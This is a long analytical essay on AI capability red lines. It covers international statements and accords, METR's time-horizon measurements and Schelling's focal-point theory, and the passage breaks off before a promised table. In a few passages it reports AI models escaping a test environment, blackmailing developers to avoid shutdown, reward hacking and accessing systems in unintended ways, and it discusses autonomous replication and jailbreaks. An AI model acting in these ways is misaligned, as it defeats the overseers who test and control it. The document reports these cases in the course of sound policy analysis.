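# Fixed Capability Red Lines for AI: Coordination Value and the Charge of Arbitrariness

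## What a capability red line is

A capability red line is a yes-or-no limit on what an AI system may be able to do, stated in advance and meant to hold without exceptions. The two standard examples are bans on AI systems that can replicate autonomously and on AI systems that give weapons uplift. A system replicates autonomously if it obtains resources, such as money and computing power, and runs copies of itself without human help. Weapons uplift is how much further a person can get toward a weapon with an AI system than with other available tools, such as a search engine or a textbook. Scientists, campaigners and some governments have asked for lines like these, partly because they hope the lines will give rivals an obvious place to stop.

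Both examples appear in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading AI scientists. The statement would rule out any AI system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and any that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The replication clause appears to pose a yes-or-no question about what a system can do. The weapons clause would be hard to write without a word of degree like "substantially", because a system can increase that ability by a little or a lot.

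METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured uplift on a harmless task. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A similar experiment on weapons work would produce a ratio, and somebody would have to decide which ratio is too high. That decision would also depend on what the model was compared with. METR compared two AI models, and a comparison with no AI at all would presumably have given a larger number.

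### Four kinds of limit

Public debate mixes up limits on use, behaviour, capability, and measurable proxies for capability. These limits forbid different things, so a system can comply with one and violate another.

A limit on use restricts what people do with AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits harmful manipulation. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, someone breaks this rule only if they market or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, and harm follows or is reasonably likely. A company that uses such a chatbot on its customers breaks the rule, but a company whose model is equally capable of manipulation does not if it never uses the model for that purpose.

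A limit on behaviour applies to the system itself, whatever its users tell it to do. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a model that must refuse all requests for help with biological weapons. The model crosses this line when it helps, even if the user tricked it with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). A model that has all the relevant knowledge but always refuses stays within the limit.

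A limit on capability would rule out that same model even though it refuses, because the limit concerns what the system could do if somebody jailbroke it, trained it further, or stole it and stripped its safeguards. For example, a model crosses a red line on replication if it manages to rent a server and start a working copy of itself there in a closed test, even if it has never tried this outside the test.

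The remaining kind of limit is set on something easier to measure than the ability itself, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Suppose the limit were 10^26 FLOP. A mediocre model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would cross it, while a more dangerous model that needed only half as much because of its clever design would not.

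The IDAIS statement mixes these kinds. Its lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover what no system should be "able to" do, which is a limit on capability, but its line on power seeking is that no system should "take actions" to increase its influence, which is a limit on behaviour. Its weapons clause can be read either way, because a model that contains the relevant knowledge but refuses every request does not increase anybody's ability as long as the refusals hold. CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* puts a ban on releasing systems "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure" under the heading of AI behaviour. The IPU, the international organisation of national parliaments, describes the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 campaign, as seeking prohibitions on what an AI system may be "built or used to do".

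The kind of limit determines when it takes effect and who has to prove what. Authorities can enforce a limit on use after the fact, by punishing the user. Under a limit on behaviour, the developer must show before release that the system will not do the forbidden thing. A limit on capability can take effect earlier, while the model is in training or in use only inside the developer's company. The IDAIS statement calls for preventing both the development and the deployment of systems that breach its lines, whereas the ban that CIVICUS Lens describes concerns release. Two people could therefore agree that no AI should be able to replicate itself and still disagree about whether a laboratory may keep such a system in-house.

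### How anyone knows what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, either before or after release. Testers have to look for abilities the model has never used, because those leave no evidence. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how testers measure what a model can do. They connect the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. They try out scaffolds and fix spurious failures on a small practice set of tasks. Then they launch about a thousand runs on a separate, larger set, and human reviewers check the suspicious ones for reward hacks, in which a model gets credit for a task without really doing it. The process takes at least one to two weeks. The same model would have scored lower with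 a poor scaffold or too small a budget. So although success in a red-line test shows that a model has the ability, failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out.

Evaluators also tend to report uncertain judgments. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on AI research before its release and concluded that it was substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, at tasks with checkable answers. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. A yes-or-no rule would have to turn this kind of judgment into a definite answer.

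### A scale without steps

Calling capability continuous means that it comes in degrees, so a system can fall between a weaker and a stronger one. The best-known scale of this sort is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines as the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, and the model is often much faster.

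To find a model's horizon, METR first times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In the form that METR (2026) set out in a March note on its modelling assumptions, which is equivalent to the one below, the chance p that a model completes a task of length t is

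p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly one half. The model goes gradually from nearly always succeeding to hardly ever succeeding, and no point on the curve marks where it stops being able to do the tasks.

Progress along the scale has been fast. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace held, horizons would grow tenfold in a year, and models would cross a 25-hour line less than a week after a 24-hour line.

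Capabilities jump from one model to the next. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. But this gap reflects what one company happened to release, and another developer could release a model with a horizon in between.

### What "can do day-long tasks" leaves out

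A natural rule based on such a scale would ban AI systems that can do day-long tasks. This wording already involves two choices, though it sounds definite.

One choice is the success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a horizon of twelve hours at 50% success and only a little over one hour at 80%, using the same tasks and the same curve. Extended to 99%, the curve would give well under a minute, which nobody should take literally. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and the result would be too sensitive to details of method. Which rate matters depends on the concern. An employer wants work that is nearly always right, but someone worried about a system copying itself might care about one success in a hundred if failed attempts take few resources and go unnoticed. A 50% horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance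 on every task of that length. On tasks of roughly its own horizon length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The other choice is the set of tasks. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a handful of optimisation problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, so neither figure is a mistake. Earlier, METR (2026) had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, raising the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Estimated horizons shifted, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise.

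Those tasks are all self-contained, clearly specified and scored automatically. The readings diverge much further on other kinds of tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that METR's scale would predict for recent models at 80% success with what OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own daily work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot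 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So a model may be able to do day-long tasks of one kind and fail at much shorter ones of another.

Even if both choices were settled, a model's position would remain uncertain. Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's twelve-hour time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the old task set had few tasks long enough to test it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of progress is therefore better known than the position of any one model, which is what a red line depends on.

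Equal distances on the time-horizon scale do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that AI capability has no good unit comparable to the degree Celsius for temperature.

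### Red lines and thresholds

A red line requires developers to stop. A threshold is a point on a measured scale at which some required response begins, which may be a ban but may also be tighter security, more testing or a report to a regulator. The IDAIS statement proposes red lines and also calls on governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. At the Seoul AI summit of 2024, 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying thresholds that frontier systems must not cross without effective mitigation, which presumably means that systems may cross them with it.

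Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 has a threshold of this kind for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation of the research is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition, and Cotra thinks it already has. The threshold is not a ban, but a treaty could use the same factor of two as a red line, and the same dispute over whether the company has reached it would then have much larger consequences.

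A threshold can also have several stages, with heavier duties as capability grows, but a red line needs a single point where permitted becomes forbidden. The OECD post suggests finding it by marking what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then working through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. According to the post, replication should be easier to define than power seeking, because copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes. But a red line on replication still has to specify how often the system must succeed, how much money it may start with and how well defended the computers are, among other things. A red line on weapons uplift has to specify who is being helped, what else that person could have used, and how much help counts as substantial. A red line on time horizon also needs a cutoff, and nothing on the scale itself singles out 24 hours, since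 models at 23 and 25 hours differ by two hours, just as models at 25 and 27 do.

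## What scientists, campaigners and governments have asked for

Eight main texts on limits for advanced AI appeared between March 2024 and November 2026, and none sets a numerical threshold at which a capability becomes unacceptable. Scientists and campaigners have mostly named things that no AI system should be able to do, while companies and governments have mostly promised testing, reporting and oversight. A developer can keep those promises regardless of what its models can do.

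### The lines that scientists and campaigners drew

The first text came out of the IDAIS meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials. The officials were enthusiastic, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but no government signed.

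IDAIS offered its red lines as a mechanism for international coordination and called the list non-exhaustive. The five lines cover replication, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception, and three of them depend on a word of degree. The weapons line uses "substantially", the power-seeking line forbids a system to "unduly" increase its power, and the cyberattack line covers attacks that a system can carry out by itself and that cause "serious" financial losses or equivalent harm. The deception line concerns systems that can mislead their makers about how likely they are to cross the other lines, so anything unclear in those lines is unclear here too. The replication line also requires judgment. It covers exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so it is unclear whether a model that trains a slightly weaker one would breach it.

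The wording is so open that people can disagree about whether a system has already crossed a line. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* suggested that some systems might have. Its example of power seeking was Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot that had told users it should be worshipped. The example is weak, but the IDAIS wording gives no way to rule it out.

The widest appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. It asks governments to agree internationally on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 individuals and 70 organisations had signed when it launched at the UN on 22 September 2025, according to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders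 Urge International Agreement* (2025). Over 300 individuals and 90 organisations have now signed. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed, but their companies did not. One Chinese developer, Z.ai, signed as an organisation. The signatories include former heads of state but no governments.

The call itself names no specific red line. The campaign's website lists ten examples without endorsing any specific one. Six are use red lines, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. The other four apply to AI systems themselves and cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, replication and systems that nobody can shut down. Some examples sound more exact than the IDAIS lines. One would ban the mass use of AI systems whose powers of persuasion "demonstrably exceed human expert levels", which an experiment could test. Another would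 ban the uncontrolled release of AI that finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. That line would move whenever defenders got faster, so a model that breached it could later comply.

Small differences in wording would matter if anyone enforced these lines. Under the IDAIS statement, no system should be able to copy itself without human approval "and assistance", so a system that waits for permission but then needs no help would breach it. The same system might pass under the Global Call's example, which mentions only authorisation. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration by Stop the Race to Replace Humans that members of the public can sign online, would forbid systems "designed so that they can self-replicate". A model that picked up the ability unintentionally in general training arguably complies. The weapons clauses also differ. The IDAIS clause covers a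 substantial increase in ability, whereas the Global Call's example would ban the deployment of any AI that helps develop such weapons, which might include a model no more useful than a chemistry textbook.

In a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, drew on recent incidents when he called AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, points out that OpenAI had confirmed an escape in July, when one of its models broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least one system had therefore already met Türk's test when he proposed it. The test is easy to apply because it depends on what a model has done, but this also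 means it comes too late to prevent the first escape and would miss a model that could escape but has not tried.

Türk asked the countries that host AI companies, and the countries in those companies' supply chains, to agree on common limits and independent verification, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports. In an open letter a week later, he urged host countries to verify what AI systems can do, make companies report serious incidents, and hold irresponsible companies accountable, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

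His letter also asked for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. On 24 September, civil society groups made this their main demand in *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which AI Safety Connect wrote with CeSIA and The Future Society. They want governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely", though "limit" could mean a ban, a cap or a slower pace. The groups complain that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and they want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that outsiders verify. That threshold could start from a limit like Anthropic's condition, progress at twice the earlier pace, but the statement does not propose a figure. It does propose an independent authority that would make developers show that their most capable systems, including those used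 only in-house, meet safety requirements.

### What companies and governments signed

Under the Seoul commitments of May 2024, AI companies promise to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Twenty companies have signed, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. This promise comes close to a red line, but it is voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. At the Seoul summit, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, urged countries to define concrete red lines together and pointed to the Beijing statement as an example to follow.

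More than two years later, national leaders still had not defined any capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president head the list of signatories to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. They insist that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control", but they don't say how anyone would establish that a system no longer was. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The call doesn't define those thresholds or propose any other consequence for crossing one.

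The initial list had leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. By 24 September, AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 heads of state and government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing when the call came out.

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of each model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. The closest thing to a yes-or-no limit is a clause that companies should ensure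 their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. This clause limits behaviour, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of roughly this kind before they signed. If it happens again, the company has to fix the problem and report it to its own board.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

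The Paris Call came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November. The Élysée published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published the same text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), with nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Developers promise mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. An inspector could check whether a company has such a mechanism, but the text does not specify when the company must use it. The words "red line" and "threshold" do not appear. Many clauses only commit the signatories to recognise or acknowledge something, and developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's objection that the declaration lacks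 teeth.

The Paris signatories agreed to develop common evaluation methods and publish results in a standard format. Any later red line would need both, since two laboratories that test the same ability in different ways can't know whether they have stopped at the same level of capability.

| Text | Who signed | Who did not | Closest to a yes-or-no limit | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
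| IDAIS statement, March 2024 | Western and Chinese scientists | Governments | No system able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help | Governments should prevent development and deployment |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies | Governments, which issued a separate statement | No development or deployment if risks stay above the company's own thresholds | The company holds back the model |
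| Global Call, September 2025 | Over 300 people and 90 organisations | Governments; OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as companies | Examples only, none endorsed | National penalties under a treaty, with an international body to verify |
| Türk's speech and letter, September 2026 | Türk alone | – | AI that escapes its test environment is too powerful | Host countries hold the company accountable |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 | More than 27 leaders | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | AI must remain under human control | States meet |
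| Statement on self-improvement, September 2026 | 22 organisations and nine individuals by 28 September | Governments and the leading developers | Limit recursive self-improvement until it is safe | An independent authority enforces the rules |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Trump and six companies | Other governments; Microsoft | Models must not access systems in unintended ways | The company fixes the problem and informs its board |
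| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | US, China, Google, Meta | Developers must be able to shut their models down | Nothing specified |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the White House Accord and the Paris Call. China signed none of the 2026 texts. The US signed only its own, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions.

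### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call asked for a working agreement by the end of 2026, but governments had not reached one by early December. Even if it had succeeded, the campaign's own plan for the year would have led only to the start of treaty talks, rather than an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Under the plan, states would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February, and a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would settle on clear and verifiable ones. By the end of the year, either a UN General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing governments would launch them.

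The campaign's account of its progress lists six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty. It also lists politicians who have spoken in favour of guardrails, but no red line that governments have adopted in response. In late September the organisers and their allies were still urging governments to open negotiations. The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to explore whether a mechanism for sharing information about serious incidents would help, but the Call does not open negotiations.

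Diplomats now seem to be looking to 2027. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20, and after the Paris meeting the UK government said it would take international AI norms to that forum, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). A late agreement could still be a good one, but models keep improving in the meantime. At the pace METR measured in November, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If models pass the eventual line before governments agree on it, governments would have to ask companies to withdraw products that people already use, which is much harder than asking them not to build something.

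### Why yes-or-no wording gathers signatures

L. Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026) for a list of short prohibitions, because people can remember and repeat them. AI companies publish long documents on how their models should behave, and legislators are drafting more, but few members of the public read them. Reif thinks violations of a long document are hard to spot and unclear rules become negotiable. With a short list, a welder or a schoolteacher could tell that somebody had broken a rule and say so. He wants every country that develops AI models to agree on the list, and his suggestions for it include "Do not deceive" and "Do not evade human oversight".

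This is an argument about politics more than engineering, and I think it is partly right.

Türk's remark about escaping AI shows how this can work, since a journalist matched the remark to a known incident the same day. But short rules can be unclear. Reif's list also includes "Do not cause harm", and people would disagree about whether a chatbot that talks someone into quitting a job has broken that rule. Reif accepts that somebody will have to fill in such details later, as centuries of commentary did for the biblical commandments. His argument is also weaker for capability red lines, because none of his rules limits what a system can do. A schoolteacher can notice that a chatbot lied to her, but it takes a team of testers to find out whether a model could copy itself to another server.

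Yes-or-no wording also lets people sign for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept the same practical result without agreeing on the theory behind it, as judges do when they find for the same party for different reasons. The Global Call mentions engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations, so somebody who cares about only one of these has a reason to sign. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a text about keeping humans in charge of AI, has backers including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the campaign group Pause AI. These groups presumably disagree about which danger is the most serious, but they don't have to settle that to sign.

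Sunstein's judges agree on who wins, but signatories of the red-line texts have often not agreed on exactly what the line would forbid. Sunstein calls this an incompletely specified agreement, in which people accept a general principle but don't agree on what it implies in particular cases. One example is a constitution that protects free speech without defining it.

People can sign the same letter calling for a red line but, because their reasons differ, disagree about where to set the cutoff. Suppose two people both support a ban on autonomous replication. One fears permanently losing control of AI, and would want the ban to cover a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts against weak defences. The other worries about criminals running large numbers of AI agents on stolen servers, and might accept such a model as long as it was too unreliable to be worth a criminal's money.

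### Whether the support depends on vagueness

Signature counts are weak evidence on whether vaguer texts attract more support. The Global Call endorses no particular line and has over 300 individual signatories, while the statement on recursive self-improvement singles out one kind of AI development and had nine individuals and 22 organisations after four days. But the Global Call launched with 20 partner organisations and has had more than a year to collect names, and neither text gives a numerical threshold. The government texts are no easier to compare. The Paris Call asks more of developers than the Finnish-Norwegian call and has fewer governments behind it, but France, Japan and the UK signed in Paris after staying out of the September call.

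The IDAIS scientists named five red lines, and Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, found "remarkable agreement" on them, Silicon UK reports. But they used "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" where they would otherwise have had to choose a cutoff. The Finnish-Norwegian call refers to capability thresholds but doesn't specify them. In both cases the drafters avoided the decision most likely to divide their signatories, though some of them may simply have thought that a short public statement was the wrong place for it.

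Rival governments can agree on a clear prohibition when they don't have to choose a cutoff on a scale. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. This is a red line on how AI is used, so it doesn't require measuring what a model can do. It may also have been easy to accept, since neither government was likely to want to hand that decision to AI. The agreement is therefore little evidence of whether they would accept a capability cutoff that stopped one of their own companies.

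The organisers of the Global Call answer that agreement on the principle has to come first, and that the definitions should then come out of "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". Reif defends this order by pointing out that the commandments came before the detailed laws. The OECD post that accompanies the campaign says that a red line works only if its definition is precise enough to test, and that policymakers, regulators and experts should draw the line. The organisers also report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop: weapons uplift, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children.

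This is a reasonable way to start. Governments rarely send negotiators to discuss a problem they don't yet accept, and a campaign of economists, former presidents and novelists has no special knowledge of what the pass mark for a replication test should be. But the workshops show agreement on topics, and two people who both consider weapons uplift an unacceptable risk can still disagree about whether a model that makes an expert 1.8 times as fast has crossed the line. The campaign also invited the participants, who were probably more favourable to red lines than the officials who would negotiate them.

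The signatures are good evidence that many people want limits, but not that they would accept any particular one. The organisers could learn more by asking existing signatories about a specific proposal. For recursive self-improvement, they could ask whether a company should have to stop once AI doubles the pace of its progress, using the figure that Anthropic already applies to itself. If most signatories accepted that figure, or agreed on another, it would be much harder to argue that their support depends on vagueness.

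## How a conspicuous line helps rivals coordinate

People who agree that there should be a limit may still want it in different places. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that if rivals gain more from stopping at the same place than from stopping at their favourite place, they can settle on whichever place stands out, even if it has no other merit. Game theorists call such a place a focal point, or Schelling point.

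### Matching without talking

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. The husband can't just go where his wife would naturally go, since she is trying to work out where he will go. They need a place so obvious that each is confident the other finds it obvious too.

Schelling put puzzles of this kind to a few dozen people. When he asked them to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they all had to tick the same square out of sixteen, 24 of 41 ticked the one in the upper left corner. When they had to match on any positive number, two fifths wrote 1. When he asked where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York without a prior arrangement, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly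 all chose noon.

Schelling called his sample unscientific, and the answers depended on whom he asked. In an interview with the Richmond Fed, he said that many of his respondents were students in 1950s New England, where most men and women attended separate colleges. Couples met in New York, and all their trains went to Grand Central. Later students almost never chose the station. Similarly, a cutoff that seems obvious to engineers in California may not seem obvious to officials in Beijing.

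People also coordinate more easily on an option that is the only one of its kind. Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked where they would go to meet. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each chose a different one.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) studied such games in the laboratory in *The Nature of Salience*. In a companion paper, *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (Mehta et al., 1994), the options differed only in their labels, so players could rely only on a shared sense of what stands out. Experiments of this sort have found that labels help players match very well as long as every way of matching pays everybody the same.

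### Ten places to stop

Suppose two AI developers must each choose one of ten capability levels at which to stop, and they can't talk to each other. Both want to stop at the same level, because whoever stops lower falls behind, but neither minds which level it is. If both choose at random, they have a one in ten chance of matching.

Now suppose one level stands out. Each developer picks it with probability s, and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. They match if both pick the conspicuous level, or if both pick something else and happen to agree:

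chance of matching = s² + (1 − s)²/9

If s is 0.9, the developers match 81% of the time. If s is 0.7, they match exactly half the time, and if s is 0.5, they match only 28% of the time. An only fairly conspicuous level therefore helps much less than one might expect, because both developers have to pick it.

Matching is harder with more developers. If six developers each independently pick the conspicuous level 90% of the time, the chance that all six do so is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Matching is also harder when several levels stand out equally. Two developers who choose at random between two such levels match half the time, and with three levels they match a third of the time. Campaigners who publish different versions of the same red line may therefore make each version less useful as a focal point.

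This calculation does not depend on whether the conspicuous level is safe or whether anyone can justify putting the line there. The developers would match just as often if the level were far too high, or so low that it ruled out harmless systems.

### Rivals who want different limits

Real rivals usually care where the limit is. Schelling therefore tried games in which the players had to match but preferred different outcomes. In one, player A got $3 and player B got $2 if both chose heads, the amounts were reversed if both chose tails, and neither got anything if they differed. In that game, 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads. Most B's accepted the smaller prize, presumably because they expected A's to choose heads and would get nothing if they didn't match.

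In another game, closer to a contest between armed rivals, two commanders each wanted as much territory as possible but also wanted to avoid a fight. Without communicating, each had to draw the line that his troops would occupy. If the lines overlapped or left a gap, there would be a battle. On each side, 14 players drew their line exactly along the river. The other 15 players drew 14 different lines. Players might also have coordinated on a road, but the map had several roads and only one river.

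AI companies and governments can talk to each other, which Schelling's players could not. He argued that conspicuous options still matter in open negotiations, because each side knows the other would rather concede a little more than have no deal. Somebody who has demanded 60% can retreat to 50% and hold firm there, but if he retreats to 49%, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. Schelling thought an arbitrary focal point could at least be defended by asking, "If not here, where?"

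The same argument applies to a capability red line. Suppose a government has agreed that no company may build a model with a time horizon above 24 hours, and a company asks for an exception at 25 hours. The extra hour hardly matters in itself, but if the government grants the exception, it will find it harder to refuse 26 because it can no longer point to the agreed limit.

Schelling used this reasoning to explain limits in war. The main powers did not use poison gas against each other's armies in the Second World War, under an agreement he describes as largely tacit. They could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been more impartial. But each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind, and "no gas" was the easiest to guess. In the Korean War, the northern border followed the Yalu River, which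 made it easier to keep the fighting on one side. The United States gave the French in Indochina equipment but not troops. It could show that it was sending no soldiers, but it could not easily have shown that it would send a few and then stop.

Schelling made the point again in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in passages reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. He asks why a country that had allowed itself ten nuclear weapons would not use eleven, or twenty. He writes that all-or-none distinctions have a simplicity "that differences of degree do not have".

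A ban on all autonomous replication resembles "no gas", though the resemblance may not hold once someone has to define a test for it. A ban on models that make a weapons expert more than 1.8 times as fast resembles "some gas", because nobody could guess that figure without being told. A 24-hour limit on time horizons falls between the two, because it is a point on a continuous scale but a day is a familiar unit.

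Schelling's examples include points on continuous scales. The 38th parallel was a strong focal point for a stalemate in Korea. Governments arguing over complicated formulas for funding UNRRA, a relief agency, settled on a flat 1% of gross national product. A number can therefore serve as a focal point if it is round or has a precedent. This is encouraging for numerical red lines, although the quantity they limit may be harder to check than national product, which governments could look up.

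The wartime cases suggest that a conspicuous limit can help rivals coordinate, but they don't show how often it does. Schelling chose limits that had held, and fear of retaliation would explain some of the restraint even if "no gas" had been a less simple rule. He said his analysis gives a better idea of where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement but does not estimate how likely one is.

Negotiators can also make an obvious option less obvious. In another of Schelling's games, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax without talking, and most split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added facts about family size and spending habits, most people went back to an equal split. He noted that someone who dislikes the obvious outcome can add definitions and details until nothing stands out. A company that dislikes a red line on day-long tasks could do this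 by disputing the success rate, the set of tasks and the scaffold.

### Small differences in payoff

Later experiments found that focal points are fragile when the players prefer different outcomes. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked people in Chicago to imagine that they and a University of Chicago student each had to choose between the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. These trials were unpaid. In paid versions, people chose between X and Y, with X the more conspicuous.

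*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a later survey that Crawford co-wrote, gives the payoffs and the share of players who chose each option. The last column below is calculated from those shares, assuming players are paired at random. Where two payoffs are listed, player 2 gets the larger one if both choose the conspicuous option, and player 1 gets it if both choose the other option.

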